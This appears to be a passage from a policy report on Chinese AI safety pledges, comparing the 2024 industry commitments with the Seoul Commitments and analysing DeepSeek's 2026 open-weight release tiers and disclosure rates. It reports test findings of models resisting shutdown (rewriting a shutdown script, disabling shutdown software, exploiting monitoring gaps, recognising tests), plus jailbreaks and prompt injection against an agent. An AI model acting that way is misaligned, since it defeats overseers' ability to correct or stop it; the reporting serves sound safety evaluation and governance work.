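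Until that happens, companies can rewrite their limits. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy, in consultation with the trustees, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. It could raise a threshold the day before a model would have crossed it without breaking its own rules.

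## The 2024 Safety Commitments beside the Seoul Commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed six AI safety commitments that the AIIA had launched. The older ethics principles treated safety as one value among several, so a text devoted to safety gave the same industry, including some of the same companies, a chance to name tests, limits and responsible people. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, called the commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken.

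### The six commitments

The English text from the China AI Industry Alliance gives each commitment a short paragraph:

- **I. Safety teams and risk management.** Each company appoints a leader responsible for AI safety and sets up specialised teams to assess risks. It defines "realistic safety risk baselines", takes "appropriate" safety measures for open-source projects, and manages risk throughout development and deployment.
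- **II. Model testing.** Red-teaming experts, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, test it before its release or update. For large models, the priorities are understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
- **III. Data protection.** Companies look for data poisoning (tampering with training data), encrypt operational data, control access to it, and stop models from leaking business secrets or users' files.
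- **IV. Infrastructure security.** They monitor the software and hardware that AI systems run on, carry out regular simulated break-ins, and prepare a response to incidents, including who is accountable.
- **V. Transparency.** They disclose their safety measures, explain what a model can do and where its limits lie, and warn the public of potential risks through model documentation, service agreements or other means.
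- **VI. Research.** They study risks in new fields such as AI agents and embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines), including bias and "uncontrollable elements", and share what they find.

Some of the 2024 commitments are clearly more specific than the 2018 and 2019 principles. Tencent had asked for "vigorous test and validation" without saying when, whereas Commitment II ties testing to a release or update. But its testing priorities are mostly the fields where customers use a chatbot. A company could test a model's medical advice thoroughly, never check whether the model would help someone make a pathogen, and still follow those priorities.

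The "baselines" in Commitment I come closest to a threshold. The Chinese version that CAICT published the following year describes them as fitting "actual needs" (符合实际需求). In computer security, a baseline is usually a minimum standard. Under Commitment I, each company sets its own, and the text doesn't specify what happens if a model falls below it. A signatory could still develop the idea into a firmer standard. DeepSeek began to do so in December 2026 with three risk tiers for its unreleased models, described in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

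### Who signed

Four of the signatories are start-ups that build large language models: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Six are large technology companies or parts of them: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, and Volcano Engine, the cloud arm of TikTok's owner ByteDance. Megvii, SenseTime, iFlytek and 4Paradigm are older AI specialists. The other three are China Mobile, the security company 360 and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. The English list translates DeepSeek's registered name as "DeepQuest" and gives MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu, so readers could easily miss both start-ups.

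One notable absentee is Moonshot. Singer named it alongside DeepSeek as a maker of open-source reasoning models that could compete with OpenAI's o1.

Phone network operators and security companies have more reason to think about encryption and break-ins than about biological weapons, which may partly explain why two of the six commitments cover data and infrastructure. The mix of signatories can't explain everything the commitments leave out, since the Seoul signatories were also a mixed group that included Samsung and IBM.

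### What matches Seoul and what is missing

The table compares the Chinese text with the one that the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced seven months earlier.

| Subject | 2024 Safety Commitments | Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A designated leader and specialised teams | Assigned roles and enough resources |
| Testing | Before a release or update | Before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
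| Transparency | Safety measures, abilities, limits and risks | How the company carries out its commitments, with exceptions |
| Data | Checks for poisoning, encryption, access controls | No comparable list |
| Infrastructure | Monitoring, simulated break-ins, incident plans | Protection of unreleased model weights |
| Open-source projects | "Appropriate" safety measures | No specific line |
| Thresholds for severe risks | None, only "baselines" | Each company sets and explains its own |
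| Promise to stop | None | No development or deployment if the risk stays above a threshold |
| Deadline | None | A published framework before the summit in France |
| Outsiders | "Oversight of all stakeholders", with no procedure | An explanation of "how, if at all" they take part |

Singer found so many shared promises, some in identical words, that he thought Seoul had directly inspired the Chinese text. He saw a similar pattern in 2023, when China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the declaration of the British-led summit at Bletchley Park. A home-grown version can make a foreign idea easier to accept. He hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul text itself at the Paris summit in February 2025. Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories by that spring. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed as of November 2025, according to the Future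 of Life Institute (2025).

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) says that the Chinese commitments "closely mirror" those made in Seoul. That is fair for responsibility, testing and transparency, but overstates the overall similarity. Thresholds and the promise to stop are the core of the Seoul text, as Singer had pointed out in January, and the Chinese text contains neither.

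The 2024 Safety Commitments do cover some subjects more fully than the Seoul Commitments. Many Chinese developers release their best models as open source, which the Safety Commitments address in a short line and the Seoul Commitments omit. The Safety Commitments also list more detailed security measures, but they don't mention theft of model weights, the one asset that the Seoul Commitments single out for protection.

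### Two clauses under the five-part test

Testing is among the most concrete of the Chinese promises, and the open-source line covers the releases that a company cannot take back.

| Part | Commitment II: testing before release | Commitment I: open-source measures |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | There: the company, through dedicated red-teaming experts | Partly there: the company |
| Action | Partly there: attack the model, with no list of dangers to test for | Missing: "appropriate" measures could be anything |
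| Trigger | There: a planned release or update | There in Chinese: the moment of open-sourcing |
| Outside check | Missing | Missing |
| Consequence | Missing | Missing |

The trigger in the second column differs between the English and Chinese versions. The English version has measures "for open-source initiatives", which could refer to a continuing activity, but the Chinese phrase (开源时) means "when open-sourcing".

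Both clauses therefore have a trigger, unlike Tencent's promise to test and the Joint Pledge's promise of human takeover. But Commitment II does not make release depend on the test results. A company could red-team a model, find that it is very good at breaking into hospital networks, and publish its weights the same day without violating the commitment. The "appropriate" measures could then range from a warning in the licence to months of work on the model's safeguards.

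### The disclosures of July 2025

CAICT tried to provide some of the missing outside scrutiny. It asked signatories to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests. It also encouraged them to share how they evaluated risk, and referred to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. Concordia AI took this as a sign that CAICT was serious, despite the lack of binding enforcement.

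In July 2025 CAICT and the AIIA launched a website with brief summaries of 43 common practices for carrying out the six commitments. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found the summaries relatively generic, with no detailed insight into individual companies. CAICT may have received much more than it published. If so, a body close to the ministry knows which signatories test their models well, while customers and foreign governments lack that information.

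### Was there a second pledge?

Elmgren and colleagues described a "second round of commitments" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that same month, July 2025, and said DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from it. A reader commented under their article that this was "highly misleading". According to the reader, the alliance had only presented a plan for its future work, which companies naturally had not signed yet, and DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original commitments.

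CAICT's announcement does not fully support either version. Yu Xiaohui, who heads CAICT and is secretary-general of the AIIA, presented the text on 26 July with representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a second government think tank. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) consists of seven commitments in the same style as the earlier six. It sets no tasks or dates for the alliance, so it is not a work plan. CAICT mentioned future work only in the announcement, promising to put the text into practice with the signatory companies through disclosure and testing.

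The announcement has no list of signatories either. The "we" in its promises refers to the members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its founding members are universities, laboratories and think tanks, and none is a commercial AI company. The document doesn't name DeepSeek or any other company.

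Concordia AI reported that five companies (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) had joined the original 17, which included DeepSeek, on the new website, bringing the total to 22. The July text was therefore a revised pledge, and nothing in CAICT's announcement shows that DeepSeek refused to sign it. It is less clear whether any company formally accepted the new wording, since the practices on the website still followed the original six commitments. The reader's claim about DeepSeek's disclosure is hard to assess because the published summaries reveal little about individual companies.

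The revision left the first five commitments essentially unchanged. Under Commitment VI, signatories now agree to assess how people might abuse AI "in high-risk scenarios", but the text doesn't define those scenarios. Yu warned at the same session that people could misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the text doesn't mention these weapons. The drafters also removed the references to agents, embodied intelligence and "uncontrollable elements", so the revised commitment focuses more on misuse and less on loss of control. In a new Commitment VII, signatories promise international cooperation, public education and training.

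The Chinese text calls self-discipline key to winning the trust of society (社会信任), while the English text replaces this with the trust of "the international community". Both aims are reasonable, but the English wording suggests an audience abroad and fits the sceptics' view that such pledges serve a reputation there. It also fits the role of CnAISDA, which Elmgren and colleagues described as mainly a voice for China in international discussions, without dedicated staff or a budget of its own.

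### The pledge on AI agents

In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed separate safety commitments for AI agents under the AIIA's leadership, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, which doesn't list the companies or the terms. The commitments were timely because OpenClaw, an agent that users can install themselves, was spreading quickly in China. On 5 February, a vulnerability database run by the industry ministry published a warning about security risks in some versions, and in March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make OpenClaw leak data.

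CAICT's tests for the first quarter of 2026 found that agents running on users' own devices seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Agents therefore need more than a general promise. The results came too soon after the pledge to measure its effect. Later results may not measure it either, because CAICT usually doesn't name the products it tests, so outsiders can't compare signatories with other developers.

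### Why the red lines are missing

Singer offered a tentative explanation for the lack of red lines in the 2024 text. China wanted AI to boost its economy, and its technology companies still felt the effects of a regulatory crackdown during the Covid pandemic. Red lines could have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI.

Official priorities are consistent with this. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), where Singer works, also found that Chinese leaders had signalled concern about safety while giving immediate priority to AI innovation and growth. TC260's 2026 framework, which describes models deceiving their testers, calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) in its opening principles. The AIIA exists largely to promote the industry. SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026) reports that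 an industry ministry official and Yu each listed priorities for AI at the alliance's February 2026 meeting. Chips, industrial uses and expansion abroad came up repeatedly, and self-discipline was part of the last item on both lists.

This evidence shows that the government wanted growth, but not that anyone removed thresholds from a draft for that reason. Officials evidently tolerated red lines in research and diplomacy at the time. CnAISDA's founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. At the same conference as the revised pledge, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework, written with Concordia AI, that sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication, among others. A companion report describes tests of 18 models against them. Singer's explanation is more plausible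 if the objection was only to companies accepting limits on their own products.

The laboratory's framework also weakens the excuse that nobody knew how to write a threshold. That excuse was fairly good in 2019 but already doubtful in early 2025, when CAICT was referring companies to American frameworks. By July that year, the drafters of the revision also had a Chinese example from an institution that helped present their text.

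The companies' wish to avoid a burdensome promise can't fully explain why the two texts differ, though sceptics would say it does. In May 2024 Zhipu accepted thresholds and a promise to stop, and in December it signed a text without them. American companies under similar commercial pressure had also accepted both terms. The drafters' priorities probably mattered more. The sceptics have a stronger case when they say a signature is worth little, since a company that sets its own thresholds gives up little by promising to have some.

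Those who see pledges as a first stage of regulation expect the detail to come later, and some of it has. In February 2026 CAICT extended its safety benchmark to deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. However, the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of that list, and a benchmark measures a danger without requiring anyone to withhold a model. Two years after the commitments, Chinese law still set no capability threshold for withholding one. Singer's narrower explanation fits these facts best, though the evidence for it remains circumstantial.

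### Zhipu's missing framework

The Future of Life Institute has reported conflicting findings on whether Zhipu, which now operates as Z.ai, has published the framework it promised in Seoul. The institute's November 2025 entry listed one, but it probably repeats what Z.ai reported about itself. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) had asked Seoul signatories to choose the description that best fitted their framework, and one option was "Published & Implementation in progress". The entry for Z.ai uses nearly the same words and identifies no document. A month before that entry, Elmgren and colleagues also concluded that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled its Seoul commitments. Z.ai had probably still published no framework by early June 2026, almost 16 months after the February 2025 deadline, and none appears to have followed since.

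Z.ai received a D- for its safety framework, the same grade as Alibaba, which had never promised a framework. Mistral, the French developer that signed alongside Z.ai, also fell short. The institute told it, too, to publish a full framework and gave it a lower grade in that category. The institute credited Z.ai with some useful arrangements for responding to incidents and for controlling risks when its own staff use its models, and considered it more transparent than its Chinese peers. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only leader among the nine companies assessed to sign the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be made safe.

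The gap mattered in practice in August 2026. Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. It released them on 28 August, after missing the date it had announced, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. The 2024 Safety Commitments did not require the delay. But because Z.ai had not published a threshold, outsiders could not tell which result had stopped the release, or whether the released model had met a standard set in advance.

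## DeepSeek's 2026 policy and the arrival of stated limits

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page policy summary containing the kind of limit that Z.ai had lacked. For example, if a model matches the world's leading closed models at hacking, DeepSeek keeps its weights private unless the company has recorded a sufficient margin of safety below a red line.

*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), by the Shanghai news site 观察者网, reports that the summary was gone from DeepSeek's website by 4 December and includes screenshots of the page from 3 and 4 December. No other outlet appears to have confirmed this. DeepSeek may have been correcting the summary or reconsidering the policy, so the rules below are best read as what the company announced on 3 December.

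### Why downloads need their own rule

DeepSeek's website and its API (the connection that lets other software call the model) use filters on the company's servers. If a criminal gets around a filter, DeepSeek can repair it and close the account. These protections don't work for downloaded weights, because the filters don't come with them and DeepSeek can't see what people do with their copies.

DeepSeek still argues for open release. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, its reasons include faster research, outside inspection of models, and local control of data. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that security teams can run open-weight models on their own machines to defend their networks. DeepSeek also has a user base to protect. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) describes widespread global adoption of Chinese open-weight models,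 so one bad release could do harm in many countries.

DeepSeek therefore assesses the two channels separately, and approval for the website or API does not carry over to the weights. Before publishing any weights, it must test the model without the service filters.

An outside test that DeepSeek commissioned shows how much the filters can matter. In Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), testers gave the model tasks in which it could rewrite a script that was about to shut it down. It did so in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia advised caution about such tests because the model often recognised that it was being tested. When testers separately adapted their attacks to get around the model's safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points,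 depending on the risk.

Testing without filters may still understate the danger, because the model keeps the refusals it learned in training, and anyone with the weights can retrain it to remove them. Press accounts of the policy mention no test of a retrained model, and Concordia worked only through the API.

### Four risks and three questions

DeepSeek covers four risks:

- **Cyberattacks:** the ability to carry out large-scale attacks on computer systems.
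- **Chemical and biological risks:** help that makes such weapons easier to design, develop, obtain, release, spread or use.
- **Harmful manipulation:** persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or swaying people who make high-stakes decisions.
- **Loss of control:** humans can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, lists self-replication, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in its goals among the behaviours that DeepSeek counts here.

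For each risk, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards in that channel can make the remaining risk acceptable. As Liu explains, DeepSeek treats a model that can deceive differently from one that also tends to. The distinction is most useful for loss of control, because in a cyberattack the criminal supplies the intention and the model only has to comply.

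The evaluators then estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, and explain how uncertain they are and why. They also record the model's marginal contribution (what it adds to the danger from existing models) and its cumulative contribution.

The safeguards are weakest for downloaded models. DeepSeek promises to filter training data, train models to behave safely and protect unreleased weights from theft. After an open release, it relies on documentation, licence terms, public reports of problems and feedback from users. 程 reports that the licence and acceptable-use terms will cover the harms in the policy. But DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which in its standard form lets people use software without restriction. The company would therefore need separate terms or a different licence, and a criminal could ignore either.

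### The three levels

DeepSeek compares each model with the strongest models anyone can download and with the leading closed models, which people can use only through a controlled service. It sets a separate level for each risk and ignores overall rankings, because a model with average scores elsewhere could still be unusually good at hacking.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
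|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary risk assessment, including tests without service filters |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a sufficient safety margin, an internal record of it, and the committee's approval |

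At any level, DeepSeek will not release a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. It can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to the news portal ifeng's technology desk.

The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global reports that they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of the teams that manage releases. That separation is weaker at the final step because product staff, who have an interest in launching, can vote on the release.

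### A strong hacker and a weak biologist

As a hypothetical example, suppose DeepSeek tests models' hacking ability with 100 simulated break-ins, and the strongest open-weight model completes 40 while the best closed model completes 70. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits.

DeepSeek's new model completes 72, so it is L3 for cyberattacks. It has less knowledge of chemical and biological weapons than the best open-weight model, so it is L1 for that risk. The strictest level applies because anyone who downloads the weights gets all of the model's abilities at once, so the low biology rating can't offset the high hacking one.

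The evaluators first consider the website and API. DeepSeek can offer the model there if filters and account checks reduce the hacking risk enough. To assess a downloadable release, the evaluators test the model without filters and find that it helps with most of the attacks. The red-line analysis shows almost no margin, so DeepSeek keeps the weights private.

DeepSeek then trains a version with less hacking skill. It completes 55 break-ins, which makes it L2, and the evaluators send it to the committee. The committee is not satisfied with the safeguards and refuses to approve the release.

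A month later, a rival publishes the weights of a model that completes 60. DeepSeek's version still completes 55, but it is now below the strongest open-weight model, so it is L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. DeepSeek could publish the weights its committee had rejected, provided they pass the ordinary assessment.

The upper reference also moves. If an American company releases a closed model that completes 90, DeepSeek's original version, which scored 72, drops from L3 to L2.

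### What the moving reference means for safety

The argument for the lower reference resembles Google DeepMind's reasoning about rival public models, which is that a release matters only for what it adds to what is already available. If a stronger model is already public, withholding DeepSeek's version would mainly hurt the researchers and security teams who want to use it. A comparison is also easier to update than a fixed score, and Anthropic had dropped some of its numerical requirements because testing methods changed so quickly.

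This argument doesn't work for the upper reference. People can use a closed model only through its owner's filters, so its launch gives criminals no weights to download. The launch doesn't make DeepSeek's model any safer to publish, yet it can lower that model's rating from L3 to L2. L2 still requires a red-line analysis, which limits the damage, but the explicit ban on publishing without a recorded margin no longer applies.

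The lower reference, which sets the standard for L1, can loosen but never tighten, because published weights stay public. A single careless developer can loosen it for everyone. If GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking when Z.ai released it, Z.ai's private decision to release it raised the level below which DeepSeek can skip its own red-line analysis.

A model that is weaker overall can also add danger that a ranking doesn't show. It may run on cheaper computers or be better at one kind of attack.

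A model at L1 can still be harmful. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 was below the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas it tested, so the model would probably be L1 in all of them. It could still help users find and exploit security flaws, though it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It also beat human baselines on some biological tests and might make certain laboratory problems easier to solve. Concordia concluded that a model with weaker dangerous capabilities does not necessarily pose less risk in deployment.

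DeepSeek's estimate of cumulative contribution partly addresses this problem. Ten releases might each add little to the one before but add a lot together, and evaluators who take that cumulative effect seriously could reject an L1 model. A firmer solution would be to require a red-line analysis at every level whenever the public reference model is close to a red line.

### Red lines from Shanghai

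观察者网 reports that DeepSeek based its red-line analysis on version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. ChinaTechNews also mentions the connection.

The first version, from July 2025, sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark risks that nobody should accept. Developers can deploy a model below the yellow lines with routine monitoring. If the model falls between the yellow and red lines, they need stronger safeguards and tighter control over who uses it. If it crosses a red line, they should suspend its development or deployment.

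DeepSeek's analysis sets out five types of red lines across its four risks. Each has three dimensions: the environment where people deploy the model, the source of the threat, and the ability that makes the harm possible. For instance, a model may have the ability to break into old hospital software, but the danger also depends on whether criminals can get the model and whether hospitals still run that software. Open weights change the source of the threat most, because anyone with enough computing power can run the model.

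DeepSeek's levels, L1 to L3, depend on how a model compares with other models, whereas the framework's zones depend on how dangerous it is. DeepSeek uses the comparison to decide which models need closer study, and the red lines to decide whether an L3 model is safe enough to publish. This could work well if the comparison didn't let dangerous models through.

DeepSeek also adopted only part of the framework. According to press accounts, the policy's limits apply to deployment and release, and none requires the company to stop training a model. This leaves a significant gap in addressing loss-of-control risks, because a model that deceives its operators or improves itself could cause problems inside the company before anyone considers releasing it.

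Concordia co-wrote the framework and was also paid to test a DeepSeek model. It says it agreed a fee in advance that did not depend on the results, and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The unflattering shutdown results make these claims credible, but it would be better if several organisations did this work.

### One risk in three documents

The treatment of cyberattacks in Chinese company texts shows how much those texts have changed since 2018. For example, a developer might be about to release a model that could help a criminal break into a hospital's network.

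| Document | What it covers | What the developer must do about this model |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent's principles (2018) | AI that withstands attacks and goes through "vigorous test and validation" | Nothing specific to misuse |
| 2024 Safety Commitments | Red-teaming before release, simulated break-ins, "appropriate" measures for open-source projects | Test the model, though not necessarily for hacking ability |
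| DeepSeek's policy (2026) | The model's own ability to carry out attacks | Test that ability without filters, compare it with other models, and withhold the weights if the conditions for its level are not met |

The simulated break-ins of 2024 protected the developer's own infrastructure. Only DeepSeek treated the model as a possible weapon and made the model's release depend on the test results.

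DeepSeek had signed the 2024 Safety Commitments, so its policy can also be read as one signatory's interpretation of "appropriate" measures for open-source projects. Tencent, which also signed, is not obliged to adopt the same interpretation.

### What is still missing

The rule for L3 models is the strictest in the policy.

| Part | DeepSeek: keeping L3 weights closed |
|---|---|
| Actor | There: the evaluators assess the model and the committee decides |
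| Action | There: do not publish the weights |
| Trigger | Partly there: an L3 rating without a "sufficient" margin, which has no number |
| Outside check | Partly there: a public summary of test results on release, but no required audit |
| Consequence | Missing |

This is about as specific as OpenAI's promise to halt "further development" of a Critical cyber model, and it is easier to verify. Outsiders can see whether DeepSeek has published a set of weights, but not whether OpenAI has stopped developing a model.

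The trigger is much harder to check because DeepSeek chooses the tests and the reference models, sets the level, and decides how much margin is sufficient. The model card (the document that accompanies a release) will list the risks DeepSeek assessed, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and give reasons for the decision. But the company does not promise to publish the full analysis of an L3 model's margin. If DeepSeek wrongly rated a dangerous model L2, outsiders would learn of the mistake only by testing the weights after their public release.

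Before release, an outside auditor could confirm the rating and read the margin record without publishing either. Concordia's work on V4 Pro shows that DeepSeek is willing to let outsiders test its models, but it was a single commission on a model already in use.

### Why the limits came in 2026

The simplest explanation is that Chinese models had become dangerous enough to need limits. When Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia tested 18 models in July 2025, none crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks. A year later, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 because of its ability to find security flaws. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese safety group had found DeepSeek's latest model could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring. DeepSeek gives a similar reason. In the passage that the newspaper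 每日经济新闻 reproduces, the company refers to a growing body of research suggesting that frontier models may already be able to cause systemic harm.

Capability explains Z.ai's delay well, because the company changed its plans for a model after seeing what it could do. It explains DeepSeek's policy less well, because the DeepSeek model that Concordia tested was behind its rivals in every dangerous area, and the policy would probably have left it at L1. DeepSeek may have written the rules for a stronger, unreleased model. However, American developers started publishing frameworks in 2023, when models were much worse at hacking than GLM-5.3, so a developer can set limits before it has a dangerous model.

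Foreign pressure is a plausible second cause. *Red Lines* (2026), an American think-tank report, called advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to US national security and counted at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable open-weight systems. A company that wants to keep foreign users has reason to show it can manage the danger.

The policy's wording is closer to that of European rules. "Systemic risk" is the European Union's legal term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's 2025 code of practice lists four such risks for developers to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. DeepSeek's list is the same except that it omits radiological and nuclear weapons. The code also asks for safety margins. DeepSeek could have taken these ideas from the Shanghai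 framework or other developers, so the resemblance doesn't prove that it wrote the policy to satisfy European regulators.

The committee is the part of DeepSeek's policy that most clearly reflects Chinese regulation. China's general ethics rules of 2023 call for review committees of at least seven members, with a chair and vice-chairs, and the AI ethics measures of April 2026 build on those rules. DeepSeek's committee has the same minimum size and a similar name. The 2023 rules also call for members from outside the organisation, but DeepSeek invites outsiders only when it sees a need.

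Neither Chinese rules nor TC260's voluntary framework required the three levels. But the framework's drafters work closely with industry. The Carnegie Endowment found that Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the second version, so companies may have had early notice of officials' concerns.

Rising capability best explains the timing of these steps, especially at Z.ai, while Chinese and probably European rules shaped the form of DeepSeek's policy. This explanation can be tested when DeepSeek trains a model that reaches L2 or L3. If the company was mainly responding to danger, it should apply its own rules even when no regulator or foreign customer is asking about them.

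## Whether published promises change what companies do

DeepSeek announced its release limits in December 2026, so they have no track record yet. Older promises have been in place long enough to have had some effect. The best way to look for an effect would be to compare internal test results from before and after a pledge at similar companies that did and did not sign it. Those results are mostly secret, so researchers rely on what developers publish and on their own tests of the models.

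### Few releases come with safety results

SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main figures. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases. Only nine of those results (1.1% of all releases) were available by launch, and the other 22 came out afterwards. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information but no result for the particular model.

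Nine companies made these 857 releases, about 95 each, so the count almost certainly includes many small updates and specialised versions as well as flagship models. Nobody would expect a full safety report for every release. If only one release in ten was a major model, or about 86 in total, and all 31 results belonged to that group, 36% of major models would have a published result, ten times the headline figure. Even on this generous assumption, only about 10% of the major models would have had a result by launch.

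Seven of the nine developers signed the 2024 Safety Commitments, if ByteDance is counted because its cloud arm signed. Moonshot and StepFun did not. Comparing the rates for signatories and non-signatories before and after December 2024 would be a fairly good test of whether the pledge made companies more open. The overall rate can't be used to test this because it combines both groups and includes models from as early as 2021.

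A signatory that publishes no test results hasn't necessarily broken its commitments. They call for testing before release and for disclosing safety measures and a model's limits, but they don't mention publishing scores. A company could test a model carefully and describe its limits in a service agreement without publishing any scores.

### Tests that stay private

China Economic Review notes that companies could have run tests privately, and DeepSeek apparently did. The South China Morning Post reported in September 2025, citing an unnamed source, that the company had evaluated its models for frontier risks such as self-replication and cyberattacks. DeepSeek did not publish the results. One suggested reason is that Chinese officials are sensitive about such findings. A developer that announces its model can help attackers may embarrass the regulators who allowed it onto the market, and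 it has little to gain.

DeepSeek was more open about ordinary risks that month. On 1 September, the day China's labelling rules took effect, it published an explanation of how it trains its models. The explanation lists internal risk rules, safety evaluations and red-teaming among the company's precautions, but gives no results. Two weeks later, Nature published DeepSeek's paper on R1, the reasoning model that had made the company famous. The paper's supplement has a long safety evaluation that covers harmful and discriminatory answers, several languages, and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as that of an OpenAI model from May 2024, and found the model much safer with the filters that run on the company's servers.

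The evaluation mostly measured whether R1 answered requests it should have refused, and much less how capable it would be in a serious attack. The timing also counts against the idea that the pledge produced the evaluation. DeepSeek signed the 2024 Safety Commitments in December 2024 and released R1 the next month without a safety report. The report came eight months later, in a peer-reviewed scientific journal. Labelling law and peer review explain DeepSeek's disclosures of September 2025 at least as well as its signature does.

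Government-backed testers have also kept results anonymous. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that in July 2025 CAICT published evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two DeepSeek models. CAICT's tests of Chinese models have found high risks but, as with its later tests of agents, most of the published results are anonymous. An earlier issue, *Abandoned?*, reports that CAICT also left scores unattributed in late 2024, when it tested 16 models against various attacks. It adds that the tests had become narrower since April 2024, when they had covered power-seeking and hostility to humanity.

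CAICT depends on companies' cooperation and may need to keep their scores anonymous to get it, since some developers might refuse to take part if a bad score could become public. But anonymity also protects careless companies, because customers can't tell which products scored badly. CAICT could give a company a year to fix its model and then publish the scores from before and after, which would preserve most of the incentive to cooperate.

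The SemiAnalysis figures are therefore good evidence of how open companies are, but poor evidence of how they test. Official sensitivity is also a weaker excuse for saying little publicly than it was in 2025. By the autumn of 2026, Z.ai had publicly attributed a delay to its model's hacking ability, and Concordia AI had published unflattering shutdown results for DeepSeek V4 Pro with DeepSeek's cooperation.

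### How the safety index arrives at its grades

The SemiAnalysis figures cover only Chinese companies, so they can't show whether Western ones do better. The Future of Life Institute applies the same questions to developers in China, the United States and Europe. The seven reviewers for its July 2026 index included Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook.

The index covers 37 indicators in six domains. Ten of them concern information sharing, nine concern current harms and six concern risk assessment. Safety frameworks, governance and "existential safety" (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities) have four each. Reviewers graded the domains they knew best against fixed standards and decided for themselves which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

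| Company | Country | Overall grade and score | Previous grade, winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | D | F | D- | C- |
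| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | D | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | F |

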